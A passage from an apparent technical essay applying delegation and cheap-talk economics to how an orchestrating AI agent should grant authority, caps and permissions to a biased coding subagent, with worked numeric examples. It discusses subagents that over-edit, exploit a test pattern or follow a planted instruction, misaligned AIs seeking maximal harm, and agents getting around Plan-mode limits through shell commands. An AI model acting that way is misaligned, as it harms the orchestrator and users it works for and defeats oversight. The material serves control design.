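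If the subagent has authority, it accepts packages that score above 0.5. If it only advises, it says yes to the same packages, and the orchestrator accepts them because a package that gets a yes is good with probability two thirds. The outcome is the same, so the orchestrator expects to gain 0.15 either way, compared with 0.16 if it could see the score.

In the rewriting problem, when the subagent reports a "large job", the orchestrator chooses the fraction it prefers. The subagent expects this, so it withholds information. Here the orchestrator can only follow the subagent's yes or ignore it, because it cannot accept a slightly smaller package. The subagent therefore loses nothing by reporting what it would have chosen.

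Giving the subagent authority is still harmful if its bias, b, is large enough. In this example the critical value is 5, where the subagent says yes to any score above 0.2 and a yes is no longer worth following. If b were 8, the orchestrator would lose 0.05 on average by giving the subagent authority, whereas if it kept the decision it would refuse and lose nothing.

*Communication and Binary Decisions*, by Malavolti, Loss and Vergé, considers an expert who doesn't consistently lean towards yes or no. Whenever there is an equilibrium that leaves the decision to the expert, both sides prefer it before the expert learns the facts, and an extra round of discussion adds nothing. An orchestrator can therefore often decide whether to delegate a yes-or-no question or only ask for advice based on other factors, such as how hard a mistake would be to undo.

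### When the conflict depends on what the subagent finds

So far b has been constant and known. In practice, a subagent may agree with the orchestrator about most modules and disagree about a few, and only the subagent knows which kind a given module is. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) analyse a small model of this in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*. In the billing example, the possible actions are a patch, a partial rewrite and a replacement, and the subagent can find any of four situations. Each cell gives the orchestrator's payoff, then the subagent's.

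| What the subagent finds | Patch | Partial rewrite | Replacement |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| One fault | 80, 80 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Several faults | 0, 0 | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
| Faults everywhere | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 100, 100 |
| A case of conflict | 120, 10 | 80, 80 | 10, 120 |

If the four situations are equally likely, a subagent with authority gives the orchestrator 72.5 on average, because it makes the right choice in the first three and replaces the module in the fourth.

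If the orchestrator only asks for advice, the subagent will request a replacement both when there are faults everywhere and when interests conflict. An orchestrator that cannot tell these cases apart expects 60 from a patch and 55 from a replacement, so it would patch, and a subagent that had found faults everywhere would stop requesting a replacement. If neither side randomizes, the subagent's advice in the best remaining equilibrium only distinguishes "one fault" from everything else, and the orchestrator gets 67.5. Handing over the decision does better because it commits the orchestrator to replacements that it would refuse if it could.

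In another equilibrium, both sides randomize. The orchestrator grants a request for replacement with probability 7/11 and otherwise patches. In a case of conflict, the subagent then gets 80 on average whether it asks for a replacement or a partial rewrite, and it asks for the partial rewrite one time in eleven. The orchestrator's average payoff is 74.1, so asking for advice is now better than handing over the decision. The risk of an unwelcome patch keeps the subagent from always asking for a replacement, and that risk disappears when the subagent decides for itself. An orchestrator and a newly started subagent probably wouldn't settle on these probabilities without practice, so the case for handing over the decision is somewhat stronger than the ranking of payoffs suggests.

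Frequent conflict reverses the ranking more decisively. If conflict arises in 60% of cases, handing over full authority gives the orchestrator 43.3, while patching every module without consulting anyone gives it 82.7.

The orchestrator may also be unsure which way a subagent leans. *Communication breakdown*, by Rush, Smirnov and Wait, adds uncertainty about the expert's bias to Crawford and Sobel's model and finds that advice can then beat delegation. Suppose a subagent is equally likely to want 0.25 more than the orchestrator or 0.25 less. Delegating gives the orchestrator a loss of 0.0625 in either case. If the subagent can say only "small" or "large", one that likes big rewrites says "large" when ω is above 0.25, and a cautious one says it when ω is above 0.75. The orchestrator responds with 0.31 or 0.69, and its loss is 0.0482. With a known bias of 0.25 in one direction, advice would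 have been worthless. Here "large" may come from a subagent that exaggerates or from a cautious one that says it only when ω is high, so the orchestrator has reason to take it seriously.

Giving a subagent authority can also change what it investigates. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (Deimen and Szalay, 2016) models an expert who chooses how much to learn about its own interests and the decision-maker's, which partly overlap. An expert with authority learns only about its own interests, while one that can only advise also learns about the decision-maker's, because this reduces what both lose through strategic communication. If a subagent's instructions reward it for passing the tax tests, letting it decide alone might mean it never checks how hard the new code will be for the company's staff to maintain.

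## How does the subagent's information advantage change the answer?

The comparison so far assumes that the subagent knows ω exactly and the orchestrator knows only that it lies between 0 and 1. If the orchestrator has skimmed the module and can place ω within a range of length R, the same results hold with b/R in place of b. The subagent's advice then carries information only if b is below R/4, and handing over the decision beats guessing if b is below R/√12, or about 0.289R.

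The table shows what this means for a subagent with a bias of 0.12.

| Range R | Loss under authority | Loss if the orchestrator decides | Better for the orchestrator |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | 0.0144 | 0.0352 | Authority |
| 0.6 | 0.0144 | 0.0219 | Authority |
| 0.45 | 0.0144 | 0.0169 | Authority |
| 0.4 | 0.0144 | 0.0133 | Keeping the decision |
| 0.2 | 0.0144 | 0.0033 | Keeping the decision |

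The loss from letting the subagent decide stays the same however much the orchestrator knows, because the subagent's choice always misses by b. This illustrates Dessein's condition for delegating, which is that the conflict must be small relative to the principal's uncertainty. It can therefore make sense for an orchestrator to give a subagent authority over an unfamiliar module, but not to give the same subagent authority over a module the orchestrator has already worked on.

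### When the subagent can also be wrong

A subagent may misread the code. Let s² be its error variance, the average squared gap between its estimate and ω, and let v be the orchestrator's error variance before it hears from the subagent. An orchestrator that acts alone on its best estimate loses v on average. A subagent with authority rewrites its estimate plus b. If its errors are as often too high as too low, the expected loss is b² + s². The orchestrator should hand over the decision rather than act alone if

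- b² + s² < v

Put another way, the information advantage, v − s², has to exceed the square of the bias.

Suppose the orchestrator knows ω is between 0.2 and 0.8, so v is 0.6²/12, or 0.03. A subagent that reads the whole module has a typical error of 0.10, so s² is 0.01. With a bias of 0.12, its expected loss is 0.0244, which is less than v, so the orchestrator should let it decide. If the subagent reads only half the files and its typical error rises to 0.15, its expected loss is 0.0369, which is more than v, so the orchestrator should act alone. The two options have equal expected loss when the subagent's typical error is about 0.125.

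If somebody has checked the subagent's earlier rewrites on similar modules, the average squared miss is b² + s², so an orchestrator can use this rule without estimating b and s² separately.

The rule leaves out the option of asking for advice. The subagent's misreadings do equal damage whether it decides or advises, so s² drops out when comparing those two options, but an unsure subagent also has less to report. In the example with a typical error of 0.10, the subagent's estimates cover a range of only 0.49 if they are evenly spread. With this bias, its advice becomes worthless when the range falls to 0.48. Asking for advice would therefore leave a loss of 0.0294, only slightly below the 0.03 if the orchestrator acts alone.

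### Losses without a conflict of interest

Some information is lost between the two models even when the bias b is zero. A subagent that has read several thousand lines of code returns a few paragraphs, and an orchestrator that decides from those paragraphs lacks the rest, which adds error variance u. A subagent with authority acts on a briefing that leaves out much of what the orchestrator knows about the whole task, which adds error variance d. With no bias, the loss is s² + d if the subagent decides and s² + u if the orchestrator does, so the model that would be missing less information should decide.

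A poor briefing can outweigh the usual advantage of letting the subagent decide. When R is 1 and b is 0.12, authority beats advice by 1/48, or 0.0208. That advantage disappears if the facts missing from the briefing typically shift the right fraction by more than 0.144. The company's plan to retire the invoicing module next month would probably shift it by more than that.

Briefing losses are easier to fix than summary losses. A Claude Code fork starts with the whole conversation, which removes most of d but leaves u. A longer final message would reduce u, but it would also fill the orchestrator's context window, which delegation was meant to avoid. A fork is therefore a better candidate for decision-making authority than a subagent that has the same bias but starts fresh.

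### When the orchestrator has reason to shade its briefing

This assumes that the orchestrator briefs the subagent honestly. Harris and Raviv (2005), in *Allocation of Decision-making Authority*, study a chief executive and a division manager who each have private information about how much to invest. Because the manager prefers larger investments, neither tells the other everything. An orchestrator that expects its subagent to rewrite too much would similarly gain by describing the job as smaller than it is, and a subagent that expected this would discount the briefing. Harris and Raviv find that delegation becomes more likely as the manager's information becomes more important, and less likely as the chief executive's does.

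In the billing example, suppose the subagent's facts about the code can move the right fraction over a range of 0.5, and the orchestrator's facts about the company can move it over another range of 0.5. A strategic briefing to the subagent would then be as vague as a strategic report to the orchestrator. Handing over the decision would lose as much information as keeping it, and the subagent's bias would add a further loss of b², so the orchestrator should keep the decision however small the bias is.

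If the company facts cover a range of only 0.4, the orchestrator should hand over the decision when b is below about 0.029, keep it when b is between 0.029 and 0.039, and hand it over again when b is between 0.039 and 0.043. Harris and Raviv explain that a larger bias makes the subagent's choice worse, but can also damage the subagent's report more than the orchestrator's briefing. In Dessein's model the principal has nothing to communicate, so a larger bias never favours delegation. The reversal matters little in this example, because the losses from handing over the decision and from keeping it differ by at most about 2% in that band.

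The answer depends on whose facts matter more, even when the bias b is tiny. *Communication and authority with a partially informed expert* (Agastya, Bag and Chakraborty, 2014) reaches a related result for an expert who knows some but not all of the relevant factors. It shows that giving the expert authority can be a mistake, and that neither delegating nor asking for advice is better in general, even when the two players' preferences are arbitrarily close. The remaining uncertainty can improve the expert's advice, even to the point of full disclosure, or make it worse. With squared losses, the amount of uncertainty doesn't affect the quality of the advice. Delegating when the bias is small is therefore safe only if the subagent has nearly all the information that matters.

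### When somebody has to collect the information

A subagent gains its information advantage by opening files and running tests, and who holds authority may affect how much of this it does. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the boss and the subordinate each choose how much effort to put into learning what the possible projects are worth, and more effort gives a higher chance of finding out.

If the subordinate only advises, its effort matters only when the boss has learned nothing. If it has authority, its effort always matters, although when it learns nothing it can still adopt the boss's suggestion. Let the subordinate's favourite project be worth 1 to it, and the boss's favourite be worth β, a number no greater than 1. The subordinate keeps looking until the cost of a slightly higher e reaches

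- 1 − E if it advises
- 1 − βE if it decides

The second is larger whenever β is below 1, so giving the subordinate authority raises its initiative. The boss also searches less after giving up authority, which raises the subordinate's initiative further.

Suppose each side's favourite project is worth 1 to itself and β to the other, and that effort E lowers the orchestrator's payoff by E² while effort e lowers the subagent's by 0.625e².

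| β | Who has authority | Subagent's chance of learning, e | Orchestrator's chance, E | Orchestrator's payoff |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 0.6 | Orchestrator | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.433 |
| 0.6 | Subagent | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.459 |
| 0.4 | Orchestrator | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.354 |
| 0.4 | Subagent | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.319 |

Giving the subagent authority makes it much better informed both when its interests overlap more with the orchestrator's and when they overlap less, but with less overlap, the gain doesn't make up for the orchestrator's loss of control. Aghion and Tirole add that a boss who already knows a subject well from experience should keep authority over it, since the subordinate's initiative adds little.

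Authority also affects whether the subordinate helps the boss investigate, for instance by pointing out which projects are worth a look. A subordinate with authority always gains when the boss is better informed, but a subordinate without authority gains only if β is greater than e. Otherwise it does better to keep the boss ignorant and get its own proposal approved. In the table, a subagent without authority would offer a little help when β is 0.6 and none when β is 0.4.

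Giving a subordinate authority usually encourages it to investigate, but may discourage it if the subordinate has an option that it likes and can take without investigating. For example, a coding subagent might be able to replace a whole module with a familiar package without reading the module. Aghion and Tirole's remedy is to rule out that option in advance.

Deimen and Szalay conclude instead that the decision-maker does better by keeping authority, however far apart the two sides' interests are, as long as they are positively correlated. In their model, the expert looks beyond its own interests only when it lacks authority. If it learned only about its own interests, the decision-maker would discount its advice, and the discount would exactly cancel what the selfish information was worth to the expert. It is therefore an equilibrium for the expert to learn things that are equally useful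 to both sides, which removes all bias from its advice.

This argument requires the decision-maker to see what the expert investigated, though not what it found. In Claude Code, the orchestrator doesn't see the subagent's tool calls by default, so it can't tell whether the subagent checked how hard the new code will be to maintain. Giving the orchestrator a list of the files the subagent opened and the tests it ran would come closer to meeting this requirement. In a companion paper, Deimen and Szalay study a headquarters that controls what the expert can learn about. They find that the expert honestly reports its conclusions but not its underlying observations, and that the outcome is the same whoever has authority. An orchestrator that chooses its subagent's files and tools has some of that control.

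Many systems pair a strong orchestrator with cheaper, weaker subagents, and the orchestrator can still have reason to let them decide. *Credibility, efficiency and the structure of authority* (Hidir and Migrow, 2021) describes a case where a strong principal should delegate to a weak agent. The two must choose between two actions, and they disagree when neither knows the facts but agree once they do. A weak agent with authority follows the principal's recommendation when it has learned nothing, because a capable principal probably has good grounds for it. The agent overrules the principal only when it has learned the truth, and the principal then agrees with its choice. So the principal loses nothing by delegating, gets more effort from the agent, and has no wish to take the authority back. An over-editing subagent doesn't fit this case, since it would still rewrite too much when fully informed.

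### What effort means for a model

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, by Athey, Bryan and Gans, models a principal who chooses whether a human or an AI makes a decision. The AI's choices are better aligned with the principal's, but the human needs a reason to work hard, and having authority can provide one. The principal may therefore give the human authority and even choose a less reliable AI. Whether an AI subagent needs similar motivation depends on what its effort consists of and who bears the burden of it.

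Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, treat effort as two hidden choices, which model to run and how many tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes) to use. Accuracy rises with tokens x as M(1 − e^(−kx)), where M is the model's maximum accuracy and k is how quickly accuracy approaches it. The agent receives a share of the result's value and pays for the tokens. Below a certain share, it uses no tokens. If that threshold is 10%, an agent that receives 20% uses enough tokens to reach half of the model's maximum accuracy, and one that receives 50% reaches four fifths. At a high enough share, the agent may switch to a more capable and expensive model. This describes a subagent bought from an outside vendor quite well, but a subagent that the orchestrator starts itself doesn't pay for its tokens, and how thoroughly it works depends on its settings, instructions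 and training.

Models do respond when told that an action will reduce their own reward. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) describes a game in which two agents each choose among several options, one of them secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which. Each agent can either answer a question of its own for a reward of 0.35, or skip the question and lose 0.10 to look up its partner's unsafe option. It can then post a warning before both make their final choices. Most of the remaining reward depends on both agents choosing correctly.

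| Model | Looked up the hidden fact | Passed it on | Both chose correctly |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90% | 89% | 78% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 51% | 51% | 22% |
| Fable 5 | 27% | 2% | 0% |
| OLMo-7B | 77% | 11% | 1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78% | 9% | 0% |

The two small models at the bottom gathered the information but mostly failed to report it, which is an extreme case of the summary loss. Fable 5 and Muse Spark 1.1 broke the game's format rules in more than half of their episodes, so lack of effort doesn't explain all of their shortfall.

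When Malenfant raised the cost of looking from 0.15 to 0.40, GPT-5.6 Sol went from looking 99% of the time to 4%. A second experiment isolated the private incentive by varying the model's share of the team's reward, with a scripted partner guaranteeing that looking would bring success and not looking would bring failure. Looking benefits the model only if its share exceeds 0.35 plus the cost. GPT-5.6 Sol never looked when its payoff from looking was 0.05 below break-even, and always looked when it was 0.05 above. Fable 5 looked in 98% of the cases where looking left it worse off, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46%, although both understood the payoffs perfectly. In their written reasoning, they sometimes put the partner's safety ahead of their own reward.

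Malenfant varied what the models earned but not who had the right to decide, so the results support only one half of Aghion and Tirole's argument, that private incentives can change how much a model investigates. They don't show that authority gives a model such an incentive. The right to decide gives a subagent no reason to work harder if it has no stake in whether the orchestrator adopts its proposal.

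Rewarding a subagent for results can lead it to stop investigating. Malenfant also used a program that rewrites a model's prompt to raise its score. Muse Spark's success rate rose from 22% to 100%, while its lookup rate fell from 51% to almost zero. The new prompts relied on a pattern in the game: the option with the best visible value was the unsafe one. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke that pattern and to zero when he reversed it. A different method credited lookups only when they improved the outcome across several versions of the hidden facts. With the prompts it produced, the model looked every time and succeeded under all the variations. A subagent with a good record may therefore have stopped investigating, and an orchestrator that judges it only by past results wouldn't notice until the code base changed.

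### Trust in some decisions and trust in all of them

Orchestrators usually have to decide how far to trust a subagent before they know its bias, its accuracy or the exact problem. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) treats all three as uncertain and adds "reach", the actions and problems available to the subagent but not to the orchestrator.

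Uncertainty about bias makes delegation less attractive under the rule b² + s² < v, because the average of b² is larger than the square of the average b. In the earlier example, if the bias is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.19, it is still 0.12 on average, but the expected loss from delegating rises from 0.0244 to 0.0293, just below the 0.03 from acting alone.

In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, misalignment outweighs better information. Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. Bob learns one value that isn't in the box before he chooses. If he wanted what Alice wants, his choices would get her 2.33 on average. But Bob values the contents at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability, which lowers her average to 1.92, so she should decide for herself even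 though she knows less.

Greater reach can still make it better to let the subagent decide. In another example, Alice has access to three boxes, and Bob has access to the same three and two better ones. They have the same beliefs and values, but on average a box is worth 0.67 to Alice if she chooses it and 1.9 if Bob does, so she could pay him a sizeable fee and still gain. A subagent with a tool that the orchestrator lacks is in Bob's position, because its advice would not let the orchestrator take the action itself. Greater reach can also do harm if it exposes the agent to worse problems or gives it worse options.

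Trusting an agent with every possible decision requires far more. Herrmann and colleagues draw on an earlier theorem that, if the two sides have the same values, the principal must "totally trust" the agent's beliefs. This means that, for any quantity and any threshold, if she learns that the agent expects the quantity to be at least that high, she must come to expect it too. If their values may differ, she must also agree with the agent's ranking of every pair of actions once she learns its beliefs and values. Any lasting disagreement means she can't trust the agent with every decision, because some possible decision depends on that disagreement.

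In the billing example, an orchestrator that knows nothing about ω should let a subagent with a bias of 0.12 decide what fraction of the module to rewrite. Suppose instead that the choice is between two instructions: "rewrite what is faulty" and "rewrite what is faulty and another 12% of the module". The subagent would always pick the second, and the orchestrator can pick the first without reading the code, so the orchestrator should make this choice itself.

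## Can authority be granted within limits?

An orchestrator that trusts a subagent with some choices but not others can fix a set of permitted actions in advance and let the subagent take whichever it prefers. The economist Bengt Holmström introduced the problem of choosing this set in 1977, and *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) characterized the best set for a wide range of preferences. The paper assumes that the principal, who sets the limits, cannot pay the agent more for some choices than for others, which is also true of most orchestrators.

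### The best cap

In the billing example, the subagent's preferred rewrite is always larger than the orchestrator's, so the natural limit is a cap. With a cap of c, the subagent rewrites ω + b of the module if that is below c, and otherwise rewrites c.

The cap changes the outcome only for modules where the subagent would like to exceed it, which are those with ω between c − b and 1. The best cap is therefore the fraction the orchestrator would choose for that group if it knew nothing else, which is the midpoint of the range:

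- c = (c − b + 1)/2, so c = 1 − b

If b is 0.20, the cap should be 0.80. The cap binds when ω is above 0.60. An orchestrator that knew only that ω was between 0.60 and 1 would choose 0.80 itself.

When ω is below 1 − 2b, the subagent overshoots by b, which adds b²(1 − 2b) to the expected loss. When ω is higher, the action is 1 − b, and the error runs from b too much to b too little, which adds 2b³/3. Together these give

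- loss under the best cap = b² − (4/3)b³

Holmström proved that no other permitted set does better in this setting, according to Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*.

| Bias b | Best cap | Loss under the cap | Loss under full authority | Loss if the orchestrator decides |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.0015 | 0.0016 | 0.0132 |
| 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.0121 | 0.0144 | 0.0352 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.0293 | 0.0400 | 0.0608 |
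| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.0540 | 0.0900 | 0.0833 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.0747 | 0.1600 | 0.0833 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

The cap matters little when the bias is small. It mainly makes delegation worthwhile for subagents that should not have full authority. Full authority is better than guessing only when the bias is below about 0.289, while capped authority is better until the bias reaches 0.50. At that point a subagent would rewrite half the module even if it found nothing wrong, so it always rewrites as much as the cap allows, and its information has no effect.

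The table overstates the cap's benefit because its figures for full authority include rewrites of more than the whole module, which are impossible. If the subagent can rewrite at most the whole module, the loss under full authority is b² − (2/3)b³, or 0.0347 at b = 0.20. Half of the cap's apparent benefit therefore comes from a limit that exists anyway.

A cap also helps an orchestrator that already knows something about the module. In the earlier example where ω was between 0.3 and 0.7 and b was 0.12, guessing gave a loss of 0.0133, slightly better than full authority. If the orchestrator lets the subagent choose any fraction up to 0.58 (b below the top of the range), the loss falls to 0.0086.

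A rough estimate of the bias is enough to set a useful cap. Suppose b is 0.20. If the orchestrator estimates it at 0.12, it will set the cap at 0.88 and lose 0.0304. If it estimates 0.30, it will set the cap at 0.70 and lose 0.0317. Both losses are close to the 0.0293 from the best cap, 0.80. The cap gives less protection against a subagent that follows a planted instruction to rewrite as much as it can. With such a subagent, a cap of 0.80 reduces the loss from 0.333 to 0.173, which is still about twice the loss from guessing.

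### When the permitted set should have gaps

A cap leaves one unbroken range of permitted actions. Alonso and Matouschek show that such a range is best when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned. Otherwise, the orchestrator can do better by also forbidding some actions in the middle of that range.

Suppose the orchestrator forbids everything between 0.4 and 0.6. A subagent that wants 0.45 will then choose 0.4, which usually suits the orchestrator, but one that wants 0.55 will choose 0.6, which makes the overshoot worse. The harm outweighs the benefit if all values of ω are equally likely, but the benefit can be greater if small jobs are much more common than large ones. In Ball and Gao's version of the condition, a single range is best for a subagent with a constant bias as long as the probability density of ω never falls at a rate faster than 1/b. At b = 0.20, the density would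 have to fall by more than about 39% for each 0.1 increase in ω before gaps could help.

Gaps can also help when the bias changes with the state. Melumad and Shibano found in 1991 that if the bias is sensitive enough to the state, the best permitted set has only two actions. *Generalized Delegation* (Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo, 2025) gives more general conditions under which the best set is a few separate actions, or separate actions plus a continuous range.

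Gaps are especially useful when the subagent can find only a few different situations. Suppose every module needs either no rewriting, half of it rewritten or all of it rewritten, with equal probability, and b is 0.20. A subagent that can choose any fraction up to 1 will rewrite 0.20, 0.70 or 1, for an average loss of 0.027. If the only permitted fractions are 0, 0.5 and 1, it will make the orchestrator's ideal choice every time. When no rewriting is needed, for example, the subagent's ideal fraction is 0.20, which is closer to 0 than to 0.5.

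In *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, Anesi and Seidmann (2009) study problems of this kind and find that the principal has to exclude some intermediate decisions to stop the agent from compromising. They compare this to a judge's instructions to a jury. Jurors who are unsure about a murder charge may be tempted to convict of manslaughter instead, so the judge tells them to convict on a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence.

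A gap can also give the subagent a reason to investigate. A subagent that had not read the module and had a bias of 0.20 would rewrite 0.70 of it, because that is its ideal on average. If the orchestrator forbids fractions around 0.70, an uninformed subagent has to choose something further from that ideal, so it gains more from finding out what the module needs. Ball and Gao show that when the bias is small, the best permitted set has both a cap and such a gap. Under some assumptions about the effort investigation takes, the principal even prefers an agent with a small bias to one with none. The two would then make different choices without information, so the principal can discourage the agent from staying uninformed with less loss to itself. This applies to a subagent only if it gains from making a better choice and is reluctant to spend effort investigating.

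### Vetoes and short lists

Restricted authority requires the orchestrator to leave the subagent's permitted choices alone. An orchestrator that is reluctant to do so might keep a veto. Dessein found that a veto usually makes the principal worse off because of how the subagent responds to it. This is surprising, since the principal could choose never to use the veto.

Suppose the orchestrator can accept a proposed rewrite or leave the module as it is, but cannot change the proposal. The subagent has a bias of 0.12 and finds ω to be 0.05, so it would like to rewrite 0.17. If the orchestrator knew this, it would leave the module alone, because its loss would be 0.0025 instead of the 0.0144 from accepting. It would likewise veto every sincere proposal below 0.24, so the subagent has to disguise its small proposals.

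In one equilibrium, the subagent proposes 0.12 when ω is below 0.12, 0.36 when ω is between 0.12 and 0.24, and its true preference when ω is higher. The orchestrator never vetoes these proposals, but its loss rises from 0.0144 to 0.0156 because the small proposals have become less informative. In a less favourable equilibrium, the loss is 0.0248. If the conflict is extreme, however, a veto can protect the orchestrator from choices that are much worse than doing nothing.

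A veto can be more useful when proposals differ in quality as well as in size. *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* (Marino, 2007) shows that a veto beats delegation at any feasible level of conflict if it stops the agent from proposing poor projects that the agent would carry out under delegation, and if such projects are common enough. A rule that rejects any rewrite that fails the tax tests is a veto of this kind, because it discourages broken code.

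An orchestrator that cannot promise to accept the subagent's choice can still restrict its own options to a short list, as in the earlier example with two fractions. *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal* (Kolotilin, Li and Li, 2013) compares this to academic tenure, where a university hears a department's recommendation but has committed to either promoting the candidate or letting them go. The list works if its options are far enough apart that the orchestrator would rather follow each recommendation than switch to the next option down. The subagent then has less reason to exaggerate, because it does not expect the orchestrator to grant slightly less than it requests.

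At b = 0.12, the best list has four fractions: about 0.15, 0.37, 0.63 and 0.85. Its loss is 0.0156, less than half the 0.0352 from ordinary advice but slightly more than the loss from full authority or a cap. A longer list can be worse. With five options, the orchestrator could keep its word only by spacing them so widely that the subagent would recommend the lowest one for only 2% of modules, and the loss would rise to 0.0184.

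The short list is better than full authority when the bias is above about 0.197. At b = 0.30, a list of two fractions, 0.34 and 0.66, gives a loss of 0.0577, compared with 0.0900 under full authority and 0.0540 under the best cap. An orchestrator with a strongly biased subagent can therefore get most of the benefit of a cap while keeping the final decision.

### When the subagent may be working against the orchestrator

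A cap suits cases where the orchestrator knows which way a subagent is biased, but the orchestrator may not know whether the subagent shares its goals at all. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies a designer who delegates to an AI that is either fully aligned or trying to do as much harm as possible. The designer can fix how often the AI acts and restrict the information it uses to choose where to act.

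One of their examples is easy to adapt to the billing module. Suppose the module has 900 functions, 400 of them faulty. The orchestrator gains 1 point for each faulty function replaced and loses 1 point for each sound one replaced. The orchestrator sets the number of replacements, and the subagent chooses which functions to replace.

If the subagent can tell exactly which functions are faulty and has to replace 400, an aligned subagent gains 400 points and a misaligned one loses 400. If it has to replace only 200, the gain and loss are each 200. The lower limit reduces the worst-case loss, but it reduces the best-case gain by the same amount.

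Suppose the subagent sees only test results, which identify 150 functions as certainly faulty and give no information about the other 750, one third of which are faulty. With a limit of 150 replacements, an aligned subagent gains 150 points. A misaligned subagent avoids the functions it knows to be faulty and replaces 150 of the others, but about 50 of those are faulty too, so it loses only about 50 points. An orchestrator that weights the worst case at 5/8 and the best at 3/8 would value this arrangement at 25 points. If the subagent had full information, the same orchestrator would do best to allow no replacements.

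The test results help because they show where a replacement would do good but not where it would do the most harm. Fudenberg and Liang find that such one-sided information is best when most cases don't need the action. When most cases do need it, the designer should let the AI see information that identifies the cases that clearly don't, but limit information that identifies the cases that most clearly do.

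They also find that a designer should rely on the AI first where the action is about as likely to help as to harm. In their medical example, treatment succeeds for 44%, 70% or 10% of patients, depending on age. A designer who becomes more cautious should stop relying on the AI for the 10% group first, then for the 70% group, and last for the 44% group.

Asking the AI for a report instead would not be safer, because if the designer treated everyone the AI reported as likely to benefit, a misaligned AI could influence how many people received treatment as well as which ones. Letting the AI decide on a fixed number of actions is therefore at least as good as following its advice with no fixed number.

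Restricting a coding subagent's information is harder than restricting a medical classifier's. A subagent has to read a function to rewrite it, and the code may reveal how much damage a bad replacement would do. One subagent could choose which functions to rewrite, seeing only test results, and another could rewrite them, though the second could still write bad code. Fudenberg and Liang also leave partial alignment to later work, so their model does not cover a subagent that is mostly helpful but rewrites too much.

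### From limits to permissions

The most direct way to limit how much code a subagent rewrites is to have a program count the changed lines and refuse edits beyond a limit. A token or money budget is a weaker substitute, because a subagent can replace a whole module with one short command.

A list of allowed tools can leave gaps in what a subagent can do. For example, a subagent with one tool for patching single functions and another for installing an approved replacement package, but no general editor, cannot easily make a change between those two in scope.

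The orchestrator can also have the subagent work on a separate copy of the code, so that nothing it does is final until someone merges the copy into the main version. This makes mistakes easy to undo, but it also brings back the temptation to trim the rewrite. The orchestrator can avoid this by deciding in advance which tests the copy must pass and merging it unchanged if it passes them.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes rules for setting such limits but does not test them. Agents would have standing permissions for routine tasks whose effects are easy to reverse. For high-stakes tasks, they would receive permissions only when needed and only for the length of the task, sometimes after a person approved them. Agents with little record of reliability would have caps on the value of their transactions, and the caps would rise as their reputations improved.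 This agrees with the theory, in which the best cap rises as the bias falls.

Under the same proposal, an agent that delegates part of its task would grant only the permissions that part requires. Permissions would also end automatically if an agent's reputation dropped suddenly or its behaviour looked suspicious. The theory suggests some care with this second rule, because if an unusually large but permitted rewrite counts as suspicious, the orchestrator has in effect kept a veto over its size.

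The limits a system enforces can differ from the ones its settings suggest. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 consequential outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace or reading a credentials file. It determines who could bring about each outcome in 13 configurations of the coding agents Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI.

| Change of setting | Possible outcomes before | Possible outcomes after |
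| :- | :- | :- |
| Codex, from asking for approval to Full Access | 597 | 599 |
| OpenCode, from Build to Plan | 537 | 537 |
| Gemini CLI, from Default to Plan | 552 | 76 |

OpenCode's Plan mode restricts the main agent's file-editing tool, but the agent can still change files by running shell commands. Gemini CLI's Plan mode also removes the shell, so it prevents most file changes.

Codex's Full Access mode mainly changes the model's authority, from "act after approval" to "act freely". The share of all outcomes that the model can bring about without a reviewer rises from 53% to 100%. The range of things the system can do hardly changes, although the name "Full Access" suggests that it widens.

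Subagents often had as much authority as the agent that started them. In Codex, this is because subagents inherit that agent's permissions, which is the opposite of what Tomašev and colleagues recommend. OpenCode's Explore subagent, which is meant to look through code, could bring about all 537 outcomes by itself, while Gemini CLI's Investigator subagent could bring about only those that involve reading.

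Chen and colleagues measured what each configuration makes possible, not how often agents do these things or how harmful the outcomes would be. They also count a reviewer as a separate participant even if it reviews carelessly. Since people approve nearly all of Claude Code's requests for single actions, a required approval may restrain an agent less than these counts imply.

These measurements also show where a cap on one number is a poor model of a permission list. The cap result assumes that actions lie on a single scale and that the subagent leans towards one end of it. Deleting a customer database isn't on the same scale as rewriting code, so a cap on the fraction rewritten wouldn't prevent it. One permission can also substitute for another, as the shell does for the file editor in OpenCode. Permissions that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. For example, a subagent that can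 both read credentials and send data to outside websites can leak the credentials. Even a cap on quantity can fail if it applies to each edit separately, because a subagent that may rewrite half the module in one edit can rewrite all of it in two.

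## What does a checkable reasoning trace change?

So far we have mostly assumed that the orchestrator can't check a subagent's report. But a subagent that has read the invoicing module can often attach evidence, such as a failing test for each faulty function, which the orchestrator can run itself. The subagent can still leave out some of the tests, but if it invents a failure, the orchestrator will see the test pass.

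### Why silence counts against the sender

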